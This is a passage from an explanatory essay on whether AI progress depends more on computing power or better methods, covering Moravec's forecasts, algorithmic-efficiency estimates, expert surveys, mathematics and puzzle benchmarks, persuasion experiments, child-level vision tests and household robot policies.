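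When Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the labels with blank or random ones, accuracy dropped from 40% to zero. The 40% also depended on running the network on 1,000 variants of each puzzle and taking the most common answer. With a single try, it solved 29.25%. Repeated revision, the feature the model is named after, added little in their tests, raising accuracy from 38.25% after one step to 40.5% at the end. They tested one publicly released copy of the model, which wasn't the strongest version.

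Because of the labels, the network needs more training before it can attempt new puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a copy that trained for 48 hours on four H100s, then took another 12,500 small training steps on the contest's puzzles. It scored 6.67% on hidden puzzles from the second version of ARC. The Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor did worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives it a verified score of 32%, compared with the 41% its developers had reported.

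Even so, 29% in a single try is a remarkable score for a network with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1. But the small network can only fill in grids, and it had to be trained separately for Sudoku, while DeepSeek-R1 can also translate, write software and answer questions about history. The result shows that one skill can need far less hardware than large models use for it, but not how much hardware a program with all their skills would need.

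ARC Prize's 2025 contest, which limits how much computing power entrants can use, offers similar evidence. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the winning entry solved 24% of the puzzles in the second version of the test, at $0.20 per puzzle. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the best commercial model at the time, solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The two were tested on different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough.

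Small language models have caught up with older large ones on broader tests as well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same amount of computation to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. It would also need much less memory. At 4 bits per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 88 gigabytes, which is too much for three gaming cards, while gpt-oss-20b's parameters would take up 10 gigabytes and fit on one.

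The largest models also improved for a while without using more training compute. Epoch AI's researchers think that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-5 likely needed less because OpenAI put more effort into training it to reason through problems step by step, which at the time brought more improvement per operation than making the model larger would have. This moved some of the computation from training to use, because a model that reasons at length does more computation every time someone uses it.

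### The case for faster machines

Moravec thought that AI had made so little progress for decades because researchers' computers had hardly improved. AI programs ran on machines of about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful. As Moravec tells it, the early laboratories had some of the largest computers in the world. Then results disappointed, funding shrank, and researchers bought cheaper machines with the same power. They paid $100,000 for 1 MIPS in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later, and $1,000, the price of a basic PC, by 1990. The power available to them began to rise only then. It reached 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998, and in those years programs became able to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

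Chess programs were the main exception, improving steadily while the rest of AI stood still. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines. Moravec attributes the improvement to "a handful of good ideas" and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions the machines could examine.

This looks like a natural experiment, but a flawed one, because chess attracted talented programmers along with the machines and is an unusually well-defined problem. Another of Moravec's examples shows that slow machines weren't always an absolute barrier. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same proof would have taken nearly five years. A laboratory that knew the program would succeed could have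 waited that long, however impractical, but nobody would have waited five years for each failed attempt along the way.

Hippke's experiment fits surprisingly well with Moravec's account. It suggests that a 70 MIPS computer could have matched Kasparov, so anyone who failed to do so with such a computer lacked the right program. But 1 MIPS is far less, and on machines that slow, even today's chess programs have little advantage over old ones.

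The best-known general argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook these programs. The simpler methods were search, such as looking ahead in chess, and learning from data.

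According to Hippke, Sutton's essay claims that more computation has improved AI by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two or less. Hippke's own chess results are hard to reconcile with that claim. But search and learning are algorithms too, and Sutton advises choosing programs that keep improving as machines get faster. In 2017, for example, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, a chess program that judged positions by rules people had written. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself on thousands of specialised processors. The program with less built-in knowledge won once there was enough computing power to train it, though Stockfish remains the better choice for an old PC.

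*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that 49 to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration came from more computing power. In each field, steady gains required exponential growth in computation. These shares are higher than the 30 to 50% that Hippke found for eight years of progress in chess, partly because they cover other fields and periods. Credit is also hard to divide when programmers write for the machines they have. A program that looks further ahead may be useless until processors are fast enough, and then the improvement depends on both.

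In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold each year. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found this less encouraging than the many people who took it as a sign that powerful AI was near. He reasoned that people already knew what AI systems could do. If those results had taken far more computation than people realised, the methods must be less effective than they had seemed, so adding more computation would achieve less.

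As a rough model, suppose that a system's abilities depend on its computation multiplied by the quality of its methods. If someone learns that a system used 1,000 times as much computation as she thought, and her view of its abilities doesn't change, she has to cut her estimate of the methods' quality by a factor of 1,000. She could instead decide that she had underestimated its abilities, but only if they were hard to judge.

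The reasoning is sound, but it relied on results that looked modest at the time, and language models have become far more capable since. It still applies when we compare machines with people, because training Grok 4 probably took far more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, yet the model is less capable than an adult. If its methods are that poor, this weakens the case for relying on more hardware but supports the claim that existing hardware is enough, because the methods have more room to improve.

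### Measuring how fast programs improve

Researchers separate the two kinds of progress by measuring how the computation needed to reach a fixed score changes over time. In 2012, a network called AlexNet transformed image recognition. By 2019, newer methods could train a network to the same accuracy on ImageNet with 1/44 of the computation. The computation needed had therefore halved every 15 to 16 months.

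More generally, suppose an old method needs C operations to reach some score and a new one needs C/f. The number f is the compute-equivalent gain. If f is 10, someone who switches to the new method can either get the same score with 90% less computation or use the same amount and get the score the old method would have reached with ten times as much.

For language models, estimates of the yearly gain from better programs range from about 3 times to 60 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year: one from Epoch AI, a guess by Dario Amodei, and one based on the falling price of using models. Epoch AI's researchers later combined many tests into a single scale and got about 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 60 in its title but 16 by another way of averaging the same kind of data.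 It is a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Its author expects about 20 in the coming year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

The table shows what these rates would mean for GPT-4, which a single H100 at full speed would need 634 years to train.

| Yearly improvement | Computation needed halves every | Time to train GPT-4's equal on one H100, three years later |
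|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 23 years |
| 6 times | 5 months | 3 years |
| 16 times | 3 months | 8 weeks |
| 60 times | 2 months | 1 day |

If better programs had cut the computation needed by a factor of 60 each year, anyone could have matched GPT-4 by March 2026 by renting one processor for about a day. Nothing like that has happened, and even a factor of 16 a year is hard to believe for this model over this period. The higher rates may still be right for other levels of ability and shorter periods.

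The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The early figure of about 3 comes from how well models predict text. Later estimates use test scores, which developers can raise by choosing training data that resembles the tests. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter gives this as a reason to think the estimate is too high. Another reason is that newer models often reason at length before answering, so part of their score comes from computation that isn't counted as training.

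The MIRI estimate also measures how little compute developers need to match what a model has already done, which is easier than doing it first. They can copy published methods, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, and if that compute is included, distillation saves nothing until people reuse the result.

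There are also very few data points. The usual method is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with the least computation at each date, and draw a line through them. Some lines go through only a handful of models, and one of these implied an improvement of 30,000 times a year. More elaborate statistics need assumptions that can be wrong. The researchers who produced the estimate of 3 assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. One of them, who wrote Epoch AI's article, now accepts a critic's point that this could have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine. His best guess, counting all kinds of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

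He is also puzzled by his own guess that methods become 10 times as efficient each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the newer model's methods should be a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the difference comes from better data. Early models trained on raw web pages, while developers now filter their data, pay experts to write more of it, and have other models generate examples for the skills they want. Better data leads to a better program without a faster machine, but computers have to generate some of that data, so the improvement still depends partly on hardware.

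### Gains that need scale

Some of the apparent progress of programs may come from bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models of up to about 30 million parameters, replacing modern components with older ones and measuring how much more computation the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, because some of their effects overlap.

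They then added estimates from other research for things they hadn't tested:

Multiplying 7.9 by 2 (for activating only part of the network for each word), 3 (for better data) and 1.6 (for better ways of splitting text) gives about 76.

That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained. They argue that most of it comes from two changes that save more computation in larger training runs.

One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since 2017, can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. In this case, therefore,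 the compute-equivalent gain f rises with the amount of computation.

The other was the switch to the Chinchilla rule from an earlier rule, which used more of any increase in computation to add parameters and less to train on more text. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the older one wastes more computation as models grow.

At the scale of leading models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP by their reckoning, Gundlach and colleagues estimate

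352 (transformers) × 3.7 (the Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

This figure is closer to 22,000 but still 6.5 times too low. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold hardware improvement they expect in a typical decade.

The large figures are extrapolations. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 requires extending a trend across five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent much more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The widening of the gap is better supported than the large figures, because it appeared within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

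If they are right, programs can appear to improve steadily without anyone inventing anything. If developers used the same transformer every year but trained it with more and more computation, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. This illustrates Sutton's lesson that the most valuable improvements were programs that could make use of bigger machines.

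Good ideas are also hard to find without a lot of hardware, because a method that will save 99% of the computation in a large run may save very little in a small one, or even do worse. A researcher with one processor could test such a method and discard it. Limits on computing power would then slow the discovery of better programs as well as their use. However, the Epoch AI article notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

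Gundlach's result suggests that someone training a program on a gaming PC would miss the largest gains from better programs but would still get a substantial part of them. A gaming card at its full rated speed does 10¹⁶ FLOP in two minutes and about 2 × 10²⁰ in a month. Other researchers have estimated that transformers already reduce the computation needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A program doesn't have to be trained on the machine that runs it. Once a large cluster has trained a transformer, a gaming PC can use the finished parameters if they fit in its memory, and so benefit from the efficiency that transformers gain at large scale. Distillation can make them fit, with some loss of ability. A small computer may therefore be able to run a program that nobody could have discovered or trained on it, just as a 486 could have run Stockfish.

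## Which human abilities were expected to be matched last, and what happened?

People once considered chess one of the highest achievements of the human mind, but machines matched the best human players in 1997, when no robot could reliably clear a table. Moravec thought he could explain why, and he used his explanation to predict the order in which machines would match human abilities.

### Moravec's landscape

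Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape in which higher ground stands for things people do better. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He compared improving computers to a flood that began to drive out human calculators and record clerks around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998. He expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048.

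Moravec expected this order because evolution made people good at what their ancestors' survival had long depended on, and left them bad at things far removed from it. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw or moved badly left fewer offspring, but being unable to do long division made no difference to survival. Moravec estimated that a person who works through instructions one by one, as a computer does, manages less than a millionth of one MIPS, or under one instruction a second. He put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, so a machine needs about 10¹⁴ times as much computing power to match the brain as to match a person at arithmetic.

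Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and grasping, are hard for machines, while arithmetic and chess are easy. Moravec argued that seeing feels effortless only because so much of the brain works on it unnoticed, and that machines match it late because it takes so many operations. In his examples from thirty years of robot vision, a 1 MIPS computer could follow a white line, a 100 MIPS computer could follow a road, and finding objects in a cluttered bin within seconds would take about 10,000 MIPS. A modern gaming card does roughly 8,000 times as many operations per second as that last figure, if we loosely count a FLOP as an instruction. So if machines still see worse than people, slow hardware is a less convincing explanation than it was in 1998.

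### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, get a machine to do it within a year.

The table gives the year by which the researchers thought there was a 50% chance of success. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 date for laundry also comes from Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*. The 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

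| Ability | Expected year (survey) | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry better than a shop employee | 2022 (2016) | No robot could do it by 2022 |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 (2016) | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 (2016) | A few driverless trucks carry freight on fixed routes |
| Wiring a new house | 2040 (2023) | Not yet |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 (2016) | A model outscored them in 2025 |
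| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 (2016), 2045 (2023) | Claimed, but too recently for journals to have judged |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023) | Claimed in September 2026 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (2016), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) | Not yet |

The researchers' order was nearly the reverse of Moravec's. In 2023 they expected machines to do laundry within ten years and put research mathematics last among 39 tasks, whereas Moravec had expected machines to match theorem proving early and hand-eye coordination late. He was closer to the truth about these two kinds of ability. The researchers may have overrated the difficulty of the work they knew best. When asked that year to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers),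 followed by science (77).

The dates deserve little trust because they depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply by 2047, but those asked about every *occupation* said 2116. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The answers also depended on whether researchers were asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached or for the probability for a given year. Their answers put machines that can do every task 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

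The newest survey has the same problem. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but surveyed the 1,580 researchers in December 2024, before most of the results in mathematics. The researchers' forecasts were 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

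### Mathematics and puzzles

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

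The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can't explain much of the rise, because even if 42% of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58%.

Models have also learned to write proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, in which the best student scored 90. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) mentions the September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the kind of problem that the researchers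 in 2023 had expected to remain unsolved until 2050. Before awarding the prize, the institute requires a solution to be published and then gives other mathematicians two years to find mistakes.

OpenAI, which made the claim, then released 722 manuscripts by the same model in October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even if only a fraction of the 722 are correct, the forecast of 2066 for publishable theorems was decades too late.

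Abstract puzzles held out for less time than their designers intended. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the coloured grids, the best commercial model was still at 37.6% at the end of 2025. In February 2026 Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average person in ARC Prize's own trials solved about 60%. (ARC-AGI-3, the successor, replaces the grids with unfamiliar games that the player has to learn.)

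### Conversation and persuasion in writing

Moravec expected social interaction to be among the last abilities that machines would match, but they have already matched people at parts of it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing machines by having a judge exchange written messages with a person and a computer and guess which was which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test with five-minute conversations for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they picked it more often than the real person. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

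GPT-4.5 did this well only when its instructions told it to play a particular kind of young person. Without that description, its rate was 36%. The model's parameters and the hardware were the same in both cases, so a paragraph of text made the difference between failing and passing. The judges had only five minutes and might have done better with an hour.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding skill, persuasion, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a written conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a language model. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a control group who chatted with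 a model about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

All the human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000. After losing to the AI, they spent two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

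Much of the models' advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. So at a human pace the models were about as skilled as elite debaters, and the rest of their advantage came from fast hardware.

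In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

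### Social skill in person

These experiments did not compare machines with people persuading face to face. Canvassers normally speak to people, so making them type probably kept them from using some of their skill. Someone speaking in person can also watch a listener's expression, change tone, or wait before answering. Hackenburg and colleagues name courtrooms and negotiations as settings where rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more. All their persuaders were also strangers, whereas people often take advice from a friend or doctor because they already trust them.

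Physical presence may matter less than this suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another in which adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. But talking on video differs from meeting in person, and persuasion is only one social skill. Calming a frightened child or noticing that a colleague is upset may depend much more on being there. It would be better to split Moravec's peak into written exchanges and social skill in person. Machines have matched people in short written exchanges with strangers, but social skill in person remains largely untested and, where it involves touch or movement, also requires a capable robot.

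### Seeing what a small child sees

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., January 2026) reported that leading models failed at visual tasks that young children can do. Its 388 questions, modelled on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, include tasks such as finding the odd one out among similar pictures and matching an object to its shadow. Adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and the next best was about 15 points lower. In a smaller trial, Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

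The models did especially badly at following a line through a tangle. Adults succeeded 89.5% of the time, GPT-5.2 31.6%, and Gemini 13.2%. Yet Gemini scores 92.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. Its knowledge may help it more on that test than its vision does, since Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model can answer 42.9% of the questions without seeing the pictures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since January, so the gap may well have narrowed.

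Hardware is probably not the cause of this failure. According to Moravec, a 1 MIPS computer could follow a white line in live video. A line that crosses others is harder to follow, but surely not so much harder that a data-centre chip is too slow. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models rely on language to compensate for weak vision, and a tangled line is very hard to describe in words. They also tested programs that generate images, which could answer by drawing on the picture, as a child would. These showed promise at following lines but were unreliable. The models seem to lack a method for retaining a shape while reasoning about it.

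### Evolution, data or easy checking?

Moravec's evolutionary explanation fits the tangled lines well. Babies inherit a visual system with a very long history, and they can track moving objects within months of birth, long before they can speak. The explanation can also account for chatbots, even though Moravec expected social interaction to be among the last abilities matched, because language is far younger than sight. But recognising objects is ancient too, and by 2015 neural networks made fewer mistakes at labelling ImageNet photos than a person who had practised the task. People have wired houses for only about 150 years, and machines can't do it. Moravec could fairly answer that an electrician relies on much older skills of hand and eye, but nearly every job mixes old skills with new ones, so the theory predicts little unless we already know which skills will be hard for machines.

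Perhaps machines instead learn first whatever people have recorded most. The internet holds trillions of words of conversation and argument, but hardly any record of the forces an electrician's fingers apply. That would explain why models can talk about wiring a house but can't wire one. However, it doesn't explain AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games. It also doesn't fit the BabyVision results, because the internet is full of pictures. One possible reply is that these pictures teach models little about tasks like tracing a string, because captions seldom mention which end leads where.

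AlphaZero could learn without human games because a computer can check who has won. When a computer can check answers, a model can make millions of attempts, and training can adjust its parameters towards whatever succeeded. This also explains why models improved so quickly at mathematics once they could reason at length. It doesn't explain why they became good at conversation, since no program can reliably tell whether a reply would comfort someone or change her mind. They learned conversation mostly by imitating text. Automatic checking also doesn't explain why the models of January 2026 couldn't follow tangled lines, since a simple program could draw endless tangles and mark the answers.

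Training data and automatic checking help most when they are combined. Models learned conversation and some mathematics from text, and automatic checking then made them much better at mathematics. House wiring has neither advantage, since there are few detailed recordings of the work and a failed attempt can ruin a wall. If this is right, matching the remaining skills will take more than faster chips. Moravec's explanation implies that old skills are matched late because they need more operations, whereas missing data and slow checking make it hard to *find* a program, even one that existing machines could easily run.

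### Did researchers choose the paradox?

The paradox may partly reflect which problems researchers chose to study. Imagine 100 tasks: 25 that are easy for both people and machines, 25 that are hard for both, 25 that are easy only for people, and 25 that are easy only for machines. There is no paradox in this set, because tasks that are easy for people are equally likely to be easy or hard for machines. But researchers have little reason to write about tasks that are easy for both, such as telling whether a lamp is on, or hard for both, such as predicting the weather on a given day next year. If they discuss only the other 50, everything that is easy for people will seem hard for machines, and vice versa.

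ARC Prize made such a choice when it deliberately looked for puzzles that were easy for people and hard for machines. Prestige also affected which human skills machines matched early and which victories people remember. Moravec notes that the program Chinook had consistently beaten the best human checkers player since 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory at chess, but checkers wasn't glamorous and few people noticed. Tracing tangled lines may also have been neglected, because few customers need a chatbot that can do it.

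Lack of effort is a poor explanation for why robots still fold laundry worse than people, though. Researchers have worked on robot hands for decades, and a company whose robot could fold clothes as well as a shop employee would easily find buyers.

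## How do robots compare with people at handling objects, and is computing power the reason?

People can usually find a key in a full pocket within a few seconds without looking. They recognize its thin, hard, toothed edge by touch, even among coins and receipts. The skin of each hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which respond to pressure, stretching and vibration. People grip the key only a little harder than they have to, because they know from experience how heavy and slippery keys are. If it starts to slip, their grip tightens within about a tenth of a second, before they have thought about it. If the key catches on the lining, they turn it and pull again. Folding a shirt depends more on sight, but people can still feel whether they have picked up one layer of cloth or two.

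Many of today's most capable robots attempt such jobs with no sense of touch at all.

### From camera images to motor commands

Roboticists call the program that chooses a robot's movements a policy. Many of the leading ones are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a model that has already learned from pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. It works like this:

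1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images from the present moment and the last few seconds. The model also receives the angles of the robot's joints.
2. A text gives the task and the next step, such as "pick up the peeler", and asks for fast work without mistakes. A separate model can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. The larger part of the network interprets the images and text. A smaller part, with 860 million parameters, starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 successive motor commands.
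4. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these commands, usually at 50 a second, and then switches to a newer batch based on newer images.

The robot follows each plan for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The commands are mostly target positions for the joints, and a simple controller pushes each joint harder the further it is from its target. The policy can't set the force of a squeeze directly, so to grip an object gently it has to command a position slightly inside the object and let the controller press. It can detect that a key has begun to slide only if the cameras can see it.

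The model runs on one H100 and takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to produce a batch. Generating the optional pictures of the near future requires four H100s and takes 1.25 seconds per picture. Each H100 can draw 700 watts, so the chips are presumably beside the robot rather than inside it.

### A hundred chores in simulated houses

The most useful recent test with fixed rules is the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which programs control a simulated two-armed robot on wheels. It has 100 household tasks in seven simulated homes. The robot has to search several rooms, open doors and drawers, and pour, wipe or slice things. For training, the organisers provide 1,950 hours of recordings, made up of 20,000 demonstrations in which people steer the same simulated robot.

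A program has one and a half times as long as those people took on average, and they took about six minutes. The organisers test the top entries on 20 private versions of each task. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, whose own entry came second, list the official results:

| Entry | Number of tasks | Full success | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 12.4% | 0.26 |
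| 2026 winner | 100 | 48.2% | 0.68 |
| 2026 second place | 100 | 41.2% | 0.62 |
| 2026 third place | 100 | 39.6% | 0.60 |
| 2026 sixth place | 100 | 28.9% | 0.48 |

Differences in tasks and time limits between the two years don't explain most of the improvement. He and colleagues measured a success rate of 38.1% on the public versions of the 50 tasks that appeared in both years, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, which had a third more time. The Huawei team The North Star came fourth in 2025 with 7.6%, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. An entry under the same name won in 2026.

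Even so, the best program fails at more than half of its attempts at chores, despite having seen 200 demonstrations of each. The contest also provides little evidence of how well programs would work in unfamiliar homes. The 2025 winner's report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), notes that objects and the robot's starting position were moved in that year's test, but there were no new kinds of object or new tasks. The 2026 contest again supplied demonstrations of every task.

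Scores that teams report themselves call for more caution. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% full success for a system called A²-MEAS on the public versions of the 100 tasks. The entry of that name scored 32.0% on the official private test. The team may have improved the system after submitting it, or picked the model that did best on the public versions.

### Real kitchens and real shirts

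Ai and colleagues tested their VLA in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or cleaning up a spill. It followed far more of them than the company's earlier models did. They report success rates often above 90% on tasks it was trained on, and rates of 60 to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. They admit that it is hard to establish whether a task is new, because so large a dataset may contain something similar under another label.

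On longer unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, the model needed a person to talk it through the steps ("open the air fryer"). When a second model, trained only on those spoken steps, gave the instructions instead, the robot did roughly as well as with a human coach. The robot could already make the movements but could not work out their order without instructions.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives lower figures for real robots. The paper's policy succeeded in 57.9% of attempts at 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts at each task. π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 26.7%.

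Developers ran these tests on their own products, and there is less independent evidence. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven policies in more than 600 paired trials on real robots, each free to choose the tasks. This is a fairer way to compare policies, but it doesn't rank them against people.

Robots are also slow. *π\*0.6* (2025), another Physical Intelligence paper, counts a T-shirt as a success if the robot takes it from a basket, folds it and stacks it within 200 seconds. The limit is 500 seconds for a button-up shirt and 600 for building and labelling a cardboard box for a factory. A shop assistant folds a T-shirt in well under a minute, so a robot could pass this test every time and still be much slower than a person.

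### A person at the controls

Remote operation helps show whether a robot's failures come from its body or its program. If a person can do a job by steering the robot's arms, the arms are good enough for that job, and a program that fails at it does so for some other reason.

By this test, the body is not what holds back the entries in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. People completed every one of the 100 tasks with the simulated robot, 200 times each, while the best program manages about half. (We can't say how often people fail, since a collection of demonstrations presumably leaves out the botched attempts.)

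A test with real shirts had a different result. Ai and colleagues had trained their model to fold laundry only on small, light robot arms. They tested it on folding a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. They compared it with ten of the company's best remote operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience. All had used the small arms, but none had folded a shirt with the large ones. Each made three attempts without practice.

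The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. At least one of the reported numbers must be slightly off, because no whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%. With so few attempts, the true rates could easily differ by ten points or more, and the operators would probably have improved with an hour's practice. But on this task the model was about as good as an expert using the same robot for the first time. Nearly anyone can fold a T-shirt by hand, so the operators' failures must have come from the arms, the grippers or the remote controls.

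The remote controls are a weakness of the test. An operator may drop a shirt because she can't feel the cloth, even if the robot's body is good enough, so her failure doesn't prove that the body is inadequate. If she succeeds where the program fails, the program lacks at least one of her advantages, which are her brain's computing power, decades of experience and a good method, but the test doesn't show which.

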